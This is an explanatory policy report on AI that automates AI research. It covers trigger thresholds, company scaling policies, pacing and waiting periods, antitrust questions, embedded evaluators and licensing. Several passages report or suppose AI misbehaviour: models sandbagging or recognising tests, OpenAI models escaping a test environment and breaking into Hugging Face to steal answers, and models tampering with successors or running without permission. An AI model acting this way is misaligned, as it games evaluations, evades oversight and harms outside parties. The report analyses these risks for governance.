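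Tests can also miss an ability altogether. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists, among the limitations of its assessment, the possibility that models have stronger covert capabilities, and recognise tests more often, than the company believes. A model that did badly on purpose would not set off the trigger. A model may also excel at tidy test problems and still be a poor researcher, which would set off the trigger too early.

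### Measured speed of progress

A speed trigger depends on how fast successive models are improving compared with some earlier period, not on what any one model can do. Its advantage is that it captures the combined effect of everything a company does, including methods nobody thought to test for.

A speed trigger does not identify the cause of an acceleration. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index grew almost twice as fast over two recent years as over the two before. The change came in April 2024, roughly when companies turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and to more reinforcement learning. AI was doing little AI research at the time. A trigger set slightly below a doubling of speed would therefore have fired for a change that had little to do with recursive self-improvement, so a useful speed trigger also needs evidence that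 AI is causing the acceleration.

The result also depends on who has the data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump and otherwise an unchanged pace. Data on internal models rules out that interpretation. The scale matters too, because a test can rank models correctly without showing how far apart they are. Suppose a test gives successive yearly models 0, 10 and 30 points. The yearly gain seems to double, from 10 points to 20. If the testers had reported the square roots of the same scores, the gains would be 3.2 and then 2.3, and progress would seem to have slowed.

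Even a perfect measurement could come late. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much AI must already be helping by the time overall progress doubles:

1. Progress comes partly from more training compute and partly from better methods. Suppose each contributes one unit a year. To get from two units to four with compute growing as before, methods must contribute three, so they have to improve three times as fast.
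2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If both matter equally and the compute for experiments doesn't grow any faster, three times the output takes 3² = 9 times the labour.
3. Because of diminishing returns, the labour needed keeps rising.

Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in its assessment of Anthropic, estimates about tenfold but calls this very uncertain. Anthropic staff informally report about twelvefold. The second step is the weaker one, because if labour counted for two thirds of the result instead of half, about five times the labour would be enough. Either way, AI would have to much more than double research labour before a trigger set at a doubling of progress fired.

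### Degree of human involvement

The remaining kind of trigger is based on how much of the research AI does and how much say people have in it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much AI research and development AI performs, how well people can oversee and intervene in what agents do, and how they divide their compute. Anthropic collects all three measurements itself, but it plans to let outside evaluators monitor them too.

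This trigger can give earlier warning than a speed trigger because people can hand work over to AI well before the resulting models exist. In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR criticised the company for overlooking that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. A threshold at full automation would miss that stage. By August, AI was completing 26% of Anthropic's research and development with only high-level supervision. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027. The extrapolation extends a few months of one company's data a long way, but it suggests that a 50% threshold could be closer than it sounds.

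It is hard to decide what the threshold should measure. Counting the steps AI carries out can trigger a decision too early, because AI may do thousands of routine steps while people make every choice that matters. A threshold that is met only when people stop signing off may never be reached, because companies can keep a person in the process for as long as they like, regardless of what that person checks.

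### What the companies have promised to do

The thresholds in the three best-known company policies combine ability and speed. Anthropic (2026) describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary framework, and version 3.4 has been in force since 8 July 2026. The OpenAI terms below come from the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, and the Google DeepMind terms come from the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. Both companies revise these documents, so later versions may differ.

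| Company | Threshold for automated AI research | What the company says it will do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost; or AI doubles the pace of progress | Record and monitor critical development work, strengthen security, assess alignment and publish risk reports |
| OpenAI, "High" | A model as useful as giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant | Tighten security |
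| OpenAI, "Critical" | A "superhuman research scientist agent"; or a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for months | Halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | AI substantially accelerates progress; or a model can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" focused on improving AI | Tighten security and review the case for safety before release or large-scale internal use |

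OpenAI's commitment to halt development is the strictest, but it also has the most distant threshold. On speed grounds, it would take effect at about five times the 2024 pace of progress. Anthropic's speed threshold is double the earlier pace, but the measures it triggers let development continue. Anthropic also lists more demanding steps for the whole industry, but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

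Anthropic has also changed its threshold as its models approached it. In February 2026, under an older version, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that this was becoming harder to rule out confidently and took more subjective judgement than it wanted. A rewrite later that month described the threshold as compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Readers could take this to mean either that models improved twice as fast or that researchers got twice as much done. An April revision specified that models must improve twice as fast, which by Cotra's reasoning is a much harder condition to meet. Anthropic had good reasons to clarify the text, but the revisions also show that a company can move a threshold it writes itself.

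### How Anthropic declared its threshold met

The current version sets three conditions. First, Anthropic must "observe or expect" progress twice as fast as both the pace it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained pace it achieved without such help. Second, AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase. Third, even greater acceleration must seem likely if the trend continues.

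METR criticised how the August risk report described the acceleration to the public. The public version put it below two, while METR calculated 1.97 from the private version. According to Brinsa, METR thought "roughly two" would have informed readers better. Both descriptions are accurate, but "below two" makes the company seem safely below a threshold it had almost reached. METR considered it plausible that the July models had already passed that threshold, though most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. No available measurement could distinguish 1.97 from 2, so whether the models had passed the threshold was a matter of judgement.

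The declaration came in the paperwork for Anthropic's sale of shares to the public. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares three versions:

- On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened.
- On 2 November, it added that this had already occurred in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
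- On 10 November, it stated that it had met the threshold, because of "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" and not because of what it had observed in current models.

On 6 November, between the last two filings, Cotra used METR's assessment to argue that the company had already passed the threshold. The day before the final filing, Anthropic wrote in its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

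A company that declares a threshold met based on what it expects can act earlier than one that waits for benchmark scores, which describe research that is already finished. But outsiders can't check an expectation. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, and forecasts for future models were among the evidence it would not let METR describe publicly. Anthropic used its discretion to declare the threshold met early, which speaks in its favour. Under the same wording, though, a less careful company could avoid declaring the threshold met by concluding that it expects no such acceleration.

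The declaration had little practical effect. Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications and would publish further reports, and Zinner found no separate announcement on its website. The company's plans at the threshold include "eyes on everything", which means recording critical development work and using AI to look for dangerous behaviour by people and AI systems. It also planned to become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than all the outsiders it pays to look for them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it reached that goal for its safeguards against biological weapons on 6 October, five weeks before the declaration. These precautions are useful, but none of them gives anyone outside the company a decision to make.

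### A hard case: approval in one minute

In a hypothetical company, AI proposes, runs and judges most experiments. An employee approves each result in a minute, up to 480 in an eight-hour day. The company trained its latest model with 5 × 10^25 operations, and its models are improving 1.6 times as fast as they did before AI took over this work.

| Trigger | Does it fire? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Compute above 10^26 | No | The training run is half that size |
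| Compute above 10^25 | Yes | It would also fire if people did all the research |
| AI could replace all research staff | Probably not | Staff still do some experiments themselves |
| AI is as useful as a very capable assistant for every researcher | Yes | It already does more than an assistant would |
| Progress has doubled | No | The pace has risen by 60% |
| The company expects progress to double | Unclear | The answer depends on a private forecast |
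| No person approves the results | No | A person approves every one |
| AI does most of the work with only high-level supervision | Yes | A one-minute look at each result is little more than that |

The company could truthfully report that a human approves everything and that progress has not doubled. A rule that requires several triggers to be met together might therefore never apply to it. Requiring only one trigger would make the rule apply immediately, but would also cause many false alarms.

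A fairly simple test can show whether the approvals mean anything. Someone could slip 20 deliberately faulty results into the 480 reviewed in a day and count how many the reviewer rejects. If the reviewer approves 18 of them, the human review is only nominal, and a human-involvement trigger should treat the research as automated. One minute per result is enough time to read a headline number, but not to check the code or question the experiment's design.

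If reviewers spent an hour on each result, refusal would be a real possibility, but each reviewer could handle only eight results a day. The company would need 60 reviewers to keep its present pace, or it would have to run fewer experiments. It therefore has a commercial reason to count the one-minute approvals as supervision, and outsiders could not disprove that claim without access to its records.

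## Speed limits and deliberate slowing

The hypothetical company that approves 480 results a day could make its reviews meaningful by running fewer experiments. Pacing applies the same idea to frontier AI as a whole. It means deliberately slowing the growth of capability without stopping it, so that people have time to understand one model before it helps build the next.

### Pacing, a pause and a prohibition

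Suppose a company would otherwise produce a better model every three months. Pacing might stretch that to six months. Under a one-year pause, the company would keep its current model until the year ended, then could return to its old speed. A prohibition on superintelligence would allow better models up to some limit, but none beyond it until certain conditions were met. An October 2025 open letter, reproduced in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, names two: "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build superintelligence safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in".

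Some writers use the word more broadly. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, by a group that forecasts AI development, defines pacing as controlling when AI above a given capability level arrives, so a short pause counts as one form of it. The group proposes four rules that a government could impose on AI companies:

- Use all compute to serve customers with existing models. This leaves nothing for training, so it amounts to a pause.
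- Use at least 70% of compute for customers and 25% for safety research with published results. That leaves 5% for making AI more capable.
- Do AI research only with models that finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months.
- Keep the estimated risk of an existential catastrophe below a limit, for example 1% a month.

The group admits that 1% a month is enormously high. US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

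### How pacing became company policy

In June 2026, Anthropic argued in *When AI builds itself* that the world had no tools for deliberately slowing self-improvement if it kept accelerating, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The company wanted people to work out how a slowdown or pause could happen before they needed one.

On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Mowshowitz counted 1,224 signatures the next day (*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*), and Willison gives a later total of 1,324. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the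 US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. They did not call for a stop or a pause (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*).

OpenAI helped write the statement and endorsed it. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had talked to White House officials about the "need to pace it as the models get more capable", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The common limits that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed in November went further. Both men described shared rules for the industry, not a slowdown by OpenAI alone.

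People can support pacing and still accept a faster rate of change than today's. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes one signatory, Dean Ball, who says that he and most of the signatories he knows have in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate". For example, if AI would otherwise make research ten times faster, a rule limiting it to three times faster would be pacing in Ball's sense, but legislatures would still have less time than they have now.

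The most detailed plan is *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, which proposes three steps. First, companies would admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with access like an employee's. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, governments would seek a global arrangement. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

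His second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), followed on 30 November. It outlines a US law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Amodei still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build AI first, expects AI to bring great benefits, and believes companies can build it safely.

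### The argument for slowing down

The case for pacing depends on four premises:

1. AI capability is growing faster than people's ability to make AI safe.
2. People would use extra time well.
3. Slowing down is feasible.
4. Rivals would not cancel the gain.

Amodei cites two reasons to worry that safety may be falling behind. AI research has accelerated since about the summer, and OpenAI models broke out of a test environment, got onto the open internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems to steal the answers to the test they were taking. The incident did little damage, but Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

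One objection is that AI can speed up safety research too. In Anthropic's experiment on supervising stronger models, Claude agents made much more progress than the human researchers. Safety also has no equivalent of a capability index, so nobody can calculate how far it lags behind capabilities or whether the gap is growing.

Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, a game theorist's assessment, doubts that people understand the problem well enough to say what would make it safe. In October 2026 he joined a working group at an event organised by FAR.AI, a safety nonprofit, to list the conditions under which starting recursive self-improvement would make sense. The suggestions ranged from fixing computer security holes to making sure that AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer thinks the members disagreed because they were imagining different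 outcomes:

- AI much like today's that hacks systems and proves theorems far more easily, but stays mostly within the digital world;
- AI that acts directly in the physical world, for example by running and building robot factories, but still reasons in terms people can follow;
- AI whose understanding of the world is so different that people cannot follow what it is doing, even if it tries to consult them.

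He compares the last outcome to asking a dog whether the family should move to Japan or Turkey. He knows of no good way to tell which outcome is likely, and isn't sure that anyone clearly anticipated several safety failures of the past two years. He also doubts that developers can hand safety research over to AI entirely. Building the AI that takes over the research would be the last safety work people did, and they would have to get it right without understanding the dangers that AI was meant to deal with.

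Conitzer's argument makes confident reassurance hard to justify, but it does not show that capability is outpacing safety. It also complicates pacing, because people cannot choose the right speed if they cannot say what would make self-improvement safe. Conitzer wants more clarity before anyone starts the process, which is a condition for starting rather than a speed limit.

Amodei says that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to show the faults that matter now. Studying them for such faults would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The delay would also give the public more time to deliberate.

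A company could easily spend that time making its models more capable. The AI Futures Project expects most research to be a mix of safety and capability work, which a regulator would struggle to separate. Its 25% rule therefore requires publication, since a company has little reason to pay for capability research that its competitors can read. A fixed limit on compute also adds most of its delay while models are still fairly weak, but the group thinks time is worth more late in an intelligence explosion, when the danger is greater and AI can help more with safety.

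The AI Futures Project believes that the US government could require a slowdown today with little preparation, using auditors inside AI companies to check how they divide their compute. But the employees who signed the July statement said that the necessary tools did not exist.

Ordering a few companies to use less compute for research is fairly easy, but deciding which uses of AI count as self-improvement is harder. For years Anthropic has used models to write code that filters training data and to make calculations on its chips more efficient. Amodei regards this as unremarkable, but each such improvement helps to build the next model. A rule against all such uses would disrupt ordinary engineering, while a rule against only fully autonomous self-improvement might not apply until most of the acceleration had happened.

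Rivals may cancel out the benefit of slowing down. Amodei notes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that slows down alone may soon fall behind. The United States faces the same problem in its competition with China.

Conitzer analyses this as a game in which two parties each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. A party that starts it gains 1, and each process causes expected damage r to both parties. If the damage adds up, starting changes a party's own result by 1 − r, whatever the other party does. Each party ends up with 1 − 2r if both start and 0 if neither does.

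Suppose r is 0.75. Each party gains 0.25 by starting, so both start, and both end up at −0.5. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party's best choice leaves both worse off. It arises whenever r is between 0.5 and 1. If r is below 0.5, both are better off starting. If r is above 1, starting harms even the party that starts, so neither has a reason to.

The game changes if two processes are no more dangerous than one, perhaps because self-improvement either always ends in catastrophe or never does. Suppose r = 1.5. If the other party has already started, the damage is coming anyway, so a party does better to join in and get the benefit, which leaves it at −0.5 instead of −1.5. If the other party holds back, starting gives −0.5 and holding back gives 0. Each party should therefore do whatever it expects the other to do. Conitzer compares this with two neighbours who like candles and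 share a house that may be extremely flammable.

The difference between these games matters for pacing. In the prisoner's dilemma, each party gains by breaking a promise to hold back, so an agreement needs penalties. In the flammable house, each party would keep the promise if it were sure the other was keeping it, so reliable inspection might be enough. But nobody knows the real value of r, and companies that disagree about it may also disagree about which game they are playing.

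### How a waiting period works

According to Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement*, the biggest question in the debate is whether to curb the use of AI to design better AI. A waiting period does this by keeping a new model out of that work for a fixed time. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day version, which works as follows:

1. Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier, and the 14 days begin.
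2. During that time, staff may not apply the new model to research that aims to make future models more capable. The promise does not cover testing, safety research or other uses.
3. Older models carry on with capability research as before.
4. After 14 days, the new model may join them.

Nobody outside the company has to approve the last step, and nobody inside has to either. The time simply runs out.

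Amodei suggests that the law initially require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified government agency could lengthen substantially. The rule would apply to frontier models with "significantly greater capabilities". BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) describes the gap between this proposal and Anthropic's own 14-day wait as a sign of the pressure from investors and competitors. Amodei says that Anthropic may lengthen its wait, and that even a short one stops a new model from immediately starting work on its successor.

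A remark from OpenAI gives some idea of what a company loses by waiting. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, as writing that having GPT-6 Astra before its general release had raised productivity so much that his team brought some plans forward by six months. Those plans were for product launches, not AI research, and companies like to praise their own models. Still, early access to a new model is clearly valuable to the company that built it.

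The details of a waiting period decide how easily a company could get round it. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that the wait should begin when the developer gives an auditor a digital fingerprint of the exact model, so that the company can't test one version and use another. The rule would cover a family of models as soon as any version was substantially more capable than the last model that completed its wait. This comparison stops a company from splitting a large advance into steps too small to count, since ten improvements of 5% each compound to 63%. A developer that said a family was not covered, and later found that it was, would face a penalty. In an emergency, the auditor could release a model early to deal with a specific incident.

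Under this proposal, a developer could keep training the same model during the wait. Banning this would encourage developers to submit fewer versions for testing. Training methods would also improve in the meantime, so capability could jump when training resumed.

### What 14, 60 or 90 days would add

The simplest calculation assumes a strict wait, during which all work on more capable models stops. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that six more generations of Claude would bring AI to the point where Anthropic could no longer stop it. Six waits of 14 days would delay that point by 84 days.

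Under a strict wait, each generation must also last at least as long as the wait. By Ord's result on generation times, capability then cannot become infinite by any fixed date. The last two columns of the table show the extreme case in which research takes no time and each generation doubles capability.

| Strict wait | Time added over six generations | Most generations in a year | Largest gain in a year |
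|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 84 days | 26 | about 67 million-fold |
| 60 days | 360 days | 6 | 64-fold |
| 90 days | 540 days | 4 | 16-fold |

A 14-day floor would prevent a mathematical singularity but would hardly restrain an intelligence explosion.

Neither Anthropic's wait nor the one Amodei proposes for the law is strict, since older models may continue the research. Suppose the new model does research s times as fast as the old one. During a wait of w days, the old model completes work that the new one would have done in w/s days. The next generation is therefore late by only

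w − w/s = w(1 − 1/s) days.

If the new model is 1.5 times as fast as the old one, and the old one keeps working during the wait, a 60-day wait delays the next model by 20 days and a 14-day wait delays it by less than five. Over six generations, the 60-day waits total 360 days but cause only 120 days of delay, and the 14-day waits total 84 days but cause only 28.

The formula assumes that the next generation takes longer to build than the wait. If research becomes so fast that the old model finishes a successor in 40 days, that successor exists before a 60-day wait is over, and the minimum generation time no longer holds. Even then, no model can help build another until its own wait has ended.

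The delay is longer when each model is a much better researcher than the last. At s = 1.1, a 60-day wait adds five or six days per generation, but at s = 5 it adds 48. A waiting period therefore slows an explosion more than it slows gradual progress. The AI Futures Project counts this as an advantage, because people who don't expect an explosion can accept the rule without expecting much delay.

More detailed simulations give similar results. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model of an intelligence explosion. In their simulations, a 60-day wait postpones superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37, again because research continues with an AI model that is only slightly worse. Lifland (2026), who works at the AI Futures Project, reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*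 that a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would postpone them by about two and four weeks, respectively.

These are medians with wide uncertainty, and both analyses rely on the same group's model, so they do not confirm each other. Lifland also assumed, generously, that the longer wait would begin in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model.

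Amodei hoped for an extra year or two. If the delay grew in proportion to the wait, an extra year would require a wait of about 174 days, based on Gould and Bostock's 60-day figure. In their results the delay grows more slowly than that, so the wait would probably have to be longer. The AI Futures Project suggests nine months, which is closer to what Amodei's goal requires than the 60 to 90 days he proposes.

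### The delayed training run

Anthropic also postponed pretraining of its next generation of models from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. According to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026), the company wants the time to protect the model against theft and improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend. No incident prompted the delay, and Anthropic will extend it if it hasn't made enough progress by January. The company has also paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. It is moving more than 100 employees to safety and security work, after moving dozens earlier.

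Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. The delay may cost Anthropic a good deal commercially, although Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that its shares rose by roughly 7% after the announcement. But Lifland's modelling puts the slowdown in the growth of AI capability at only two or three days, which he considers a slight underestimate. Researchers keep looking for better methods during the six weeks, and the run that starts in January can use what they find.

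The delay is more useful if Anthropic finishes the security work in that time. A thief who copies a model gets all of its abilities at once and does not have to observe any waiting period.

### Is this slow enough?

Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, thinks that Anthropic should stop altogether. He compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where driving slightly slower does not help much. He objects that Amodei considers 60 to 90 days desirable but will not adopt them unless competitors do too. He thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay doing so, whatever others do.

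If a company really is on that course, Häggström's principle is hard to dispute, but it does not settle how much a unilateral stop would achieve. In the prisoner's dilemma, the other party carries on regardless. Häggström's side of the debate hopes that a company that stopped and explained why would change other people's minds, but nobody has tested that. He also assumes in his 84-day figure that nothing happens during each wait, so the real delay would be even shorter than the one he finds inadequate.

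Lifland is more favourable. He calls the 14-day wait "non-negligible" and good practice for longer waits. He mainly disagrees about how long researchers need to learn how to make superintelligence safe, which he thinks is many years rather than one or two. No American law could secure that much time by itself. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed, he would resume as slowly as competition allowed.

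Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, criticizes Amodei's belief that careful work can make the risks very small. He accepts that safeguards handle most problems with today's systems, but says Amodei asserts the same about much stronger AI without arguing for it. Mowshowitz also thinks Anthropic's own race towards superintelligence encourages others to race. But he agrees with Amodei that states should be free to pass stricter laws than the federal government, and that companies should remain liable for harm even if they follow the rules.

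How much slowing is enough depends mostly on how hard the safety problem is. A long waiting period could provide much of the time needed if the problem takes a year or two of work, but if it takes decades, the waits under discussion make little difference, except as practice for stronger measures.

### May competitors agree to slow down?

Antitrust law is meant to stop competitors from making agreements that leave customers worse off. An agreement to improve products more slowly can look like one of these, even if its purpose is safety. Amodei acknowledged in September that some kinds of coordination between AI companies are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

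On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, as AP reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver to let companies hold safety talks. Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

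Both could be right about different things. A company can adopt a waiting period for its own models without anyone's permission, as Anthropic did. But if four companies want to promise each other that they will wait 90 days, they have to discuss their development schedules, which competitors are normally expected to keep from each other. Without legal protection, their lawyers may well advise against this discussion, leaving each company to guess what the others will do.

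Under a waiver, companies could use safety talks to divide up markets or delay products for profit, and the largest could agree on standards that smaller rivals cannot afford to meet. Regulators could instead publish guidance on which conversations they consider acceptable, but that might not stop private customers from suing.

Legislation would avoid much of this difficulty. If Congress set the same waiting period for every frontier company, the companies would not need an agreement with one another. Elected representatives, rather than the companies, would then decide how long the wait should be.

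## Outside inspection and the power to stop a developer

A waiting period is only a promise unless outsiders can check that the company's staff are keeping to it, and can act if they are not. Outsiders can hold four powers over an AI company. Suppose that on the fifth day of a 14-day wait, staff start using the new model to develop its successor.

- An outsider with the power to see has access to the company's models, records and staff, and could find the breach in the logs.
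- An outsider with the power to report could tell a regulator or the public about it without the company's permission.
- An outsider with the power to advise could recommend that the wait start again. The company would have to listen but could refuse.
- An outsider with the power to forbid could order the company to take the model off that work, under a penalty severe enough to make it obey.

Someone can hold one of these powers without the others. A judge can forbid something after seeing only the evidence lawyers present, and an evaluator can see almost everything inside a company but have signed a contract not to disclose it. The power to forbid is of little use without the power to see, because a regulator that relies on the company for information learns of a danger only when the company chooses to mention it.

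### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and executives of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Despite its name, the accord is about frontier AI in general, since Trump ordered federal agencies the same day to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). The executives were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang, who heads the chipmaker Nvidia.

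webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out the text in detail. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, during both training and deployment. They cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking into other systems.
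2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

Only the third layer involves anyone outside the company. The board committee may be independent of the managers, but it is still part of the company. The dangers listed in the accord do not include automated AI research, although controls that apply during training could cover it.

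If a check fails, the company is supposed to fix the problem. Suppose the auditor finds that the monitoring software misses a third of the AI agents working on the company's research. The auditor tells the board committee, which should make sure managers fix the software. None of the four layers requires the company to tell the government or to switch the agents off in the meantime, so the company, not the auditor, decides whether work continues.

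The accord is voluntary and adds no regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), while Trump's adviser David Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility". *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) notes that several of the practices were already in place. The signatories did accept that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, so it would be harder for them to call such a law unreasonable.

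On the day of the signing, Basu writes, the New York Times reported that executives at OpenAI, one of the six companies, had dismissed safety warnings from staff months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If so, OpenAI's internal checks failed because the staff who saw the danger had no power to make anyone act on their warnings. The accord does not give that power to an outsider either.

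In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that set up a voluntary review of certain frontier models before release, under which US officials see a model only if its developer agrees. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* contrasts this with President Biden's mandatory approach, which Trump had revoked on his first day back in office.

### Evaluators inside the company

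Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research tests AI systems for deception, and its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives several reasons why testing at that point is too late. A misaligned model could tamper with its successor, or set itself running without permission, while only company staff are using it. Much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model, and evaluators can't learn this by testing the model alone. Models may also recognise that they are being tested. The attack on Hugging Face arose much earlier in development, so a test of the final version could not have caught it.

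Apollo is preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it would benefit if companies accepted the argument. But the point about timing is sound, especially for recursive self-improvement.

Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in September. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), these evaluators observe models during training, follow decisions about how to build and use them, and talk directly to employees, so that they can check whether the company keeps its safety promises. Accenture, a large consulting firm, will test models and their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

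In October, six METR employees followed and received company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, as an evaluator and mentions early talks with Hugging Face. The other signatories of the White House accord promised in it to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, but a week's visit to look at whatever the company had prepared could satisfy that promise.

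Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, stressed that Anthropic could not veto METR's conclusions, while EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) stressed that the company could require METR to remove certain sensitive findings. Both are right. In its November assessment of the pace of research, METR published its conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind them. METR therefore has extensive access, but its power to report what it sees is limited and it has no power to stop the company.

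SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have to withdraw. SE Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants.

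METR's record suggests that it does not go easy on Anthropic, despite the social ties between them. It said publicly that the company's August risk report had understated how much research had accelerated. Revocable access is a harder problem. Amodei compares embedded evaluators with the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks, but a bank cannot remove those supervisors. An evaluator who can lose access at any time has a reason to avoid a serious quarrel, and the public would not know which criticisms the evaluator had withheld.

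A law could remove that problem by making companies admit evaluators, as Amodei proposed in November. Somebody would still have to choose and pay them. Anthropic's own standard is that evaluators should hold no shares in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture does not fit this standard well, because it makes money by helping businesses adopt AI and is investing alongside the company it evaluates. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation, and no standard for what evaluators may see or how they should report it. One solution would be to charge all frontier companies a levy and have a public body assign the evaluators.

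Access is also not enough if nobody can check the evaluators' work. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said expertise and repeatable tests matter too, according to EconoTimes. If a second team can run the same test and get the same answer, the first team's personal connections matter less.

### A licence on the aviation model

In June 2026, Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposed giving the US government the power to forbid the release of a model. He had previously favoured transparency laws, because in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, and badly aimed rules could have created paperwork while missing the real dangers. He now thinks the risks are clear enough to regulate frontier AI as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aircraft. It would work roughly as follows:

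1. A developer trains a model with more than a set amount of compute.
2. A qualified third party tests the model for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could make the other three worse.
3. If the results show an unacceptable risk, the government may block or deter deployment. It may do so only on those four grounds, with protections against political favouritism.

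Developers would also have to protect their models against theft and report serious incidents promptly. The testers could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

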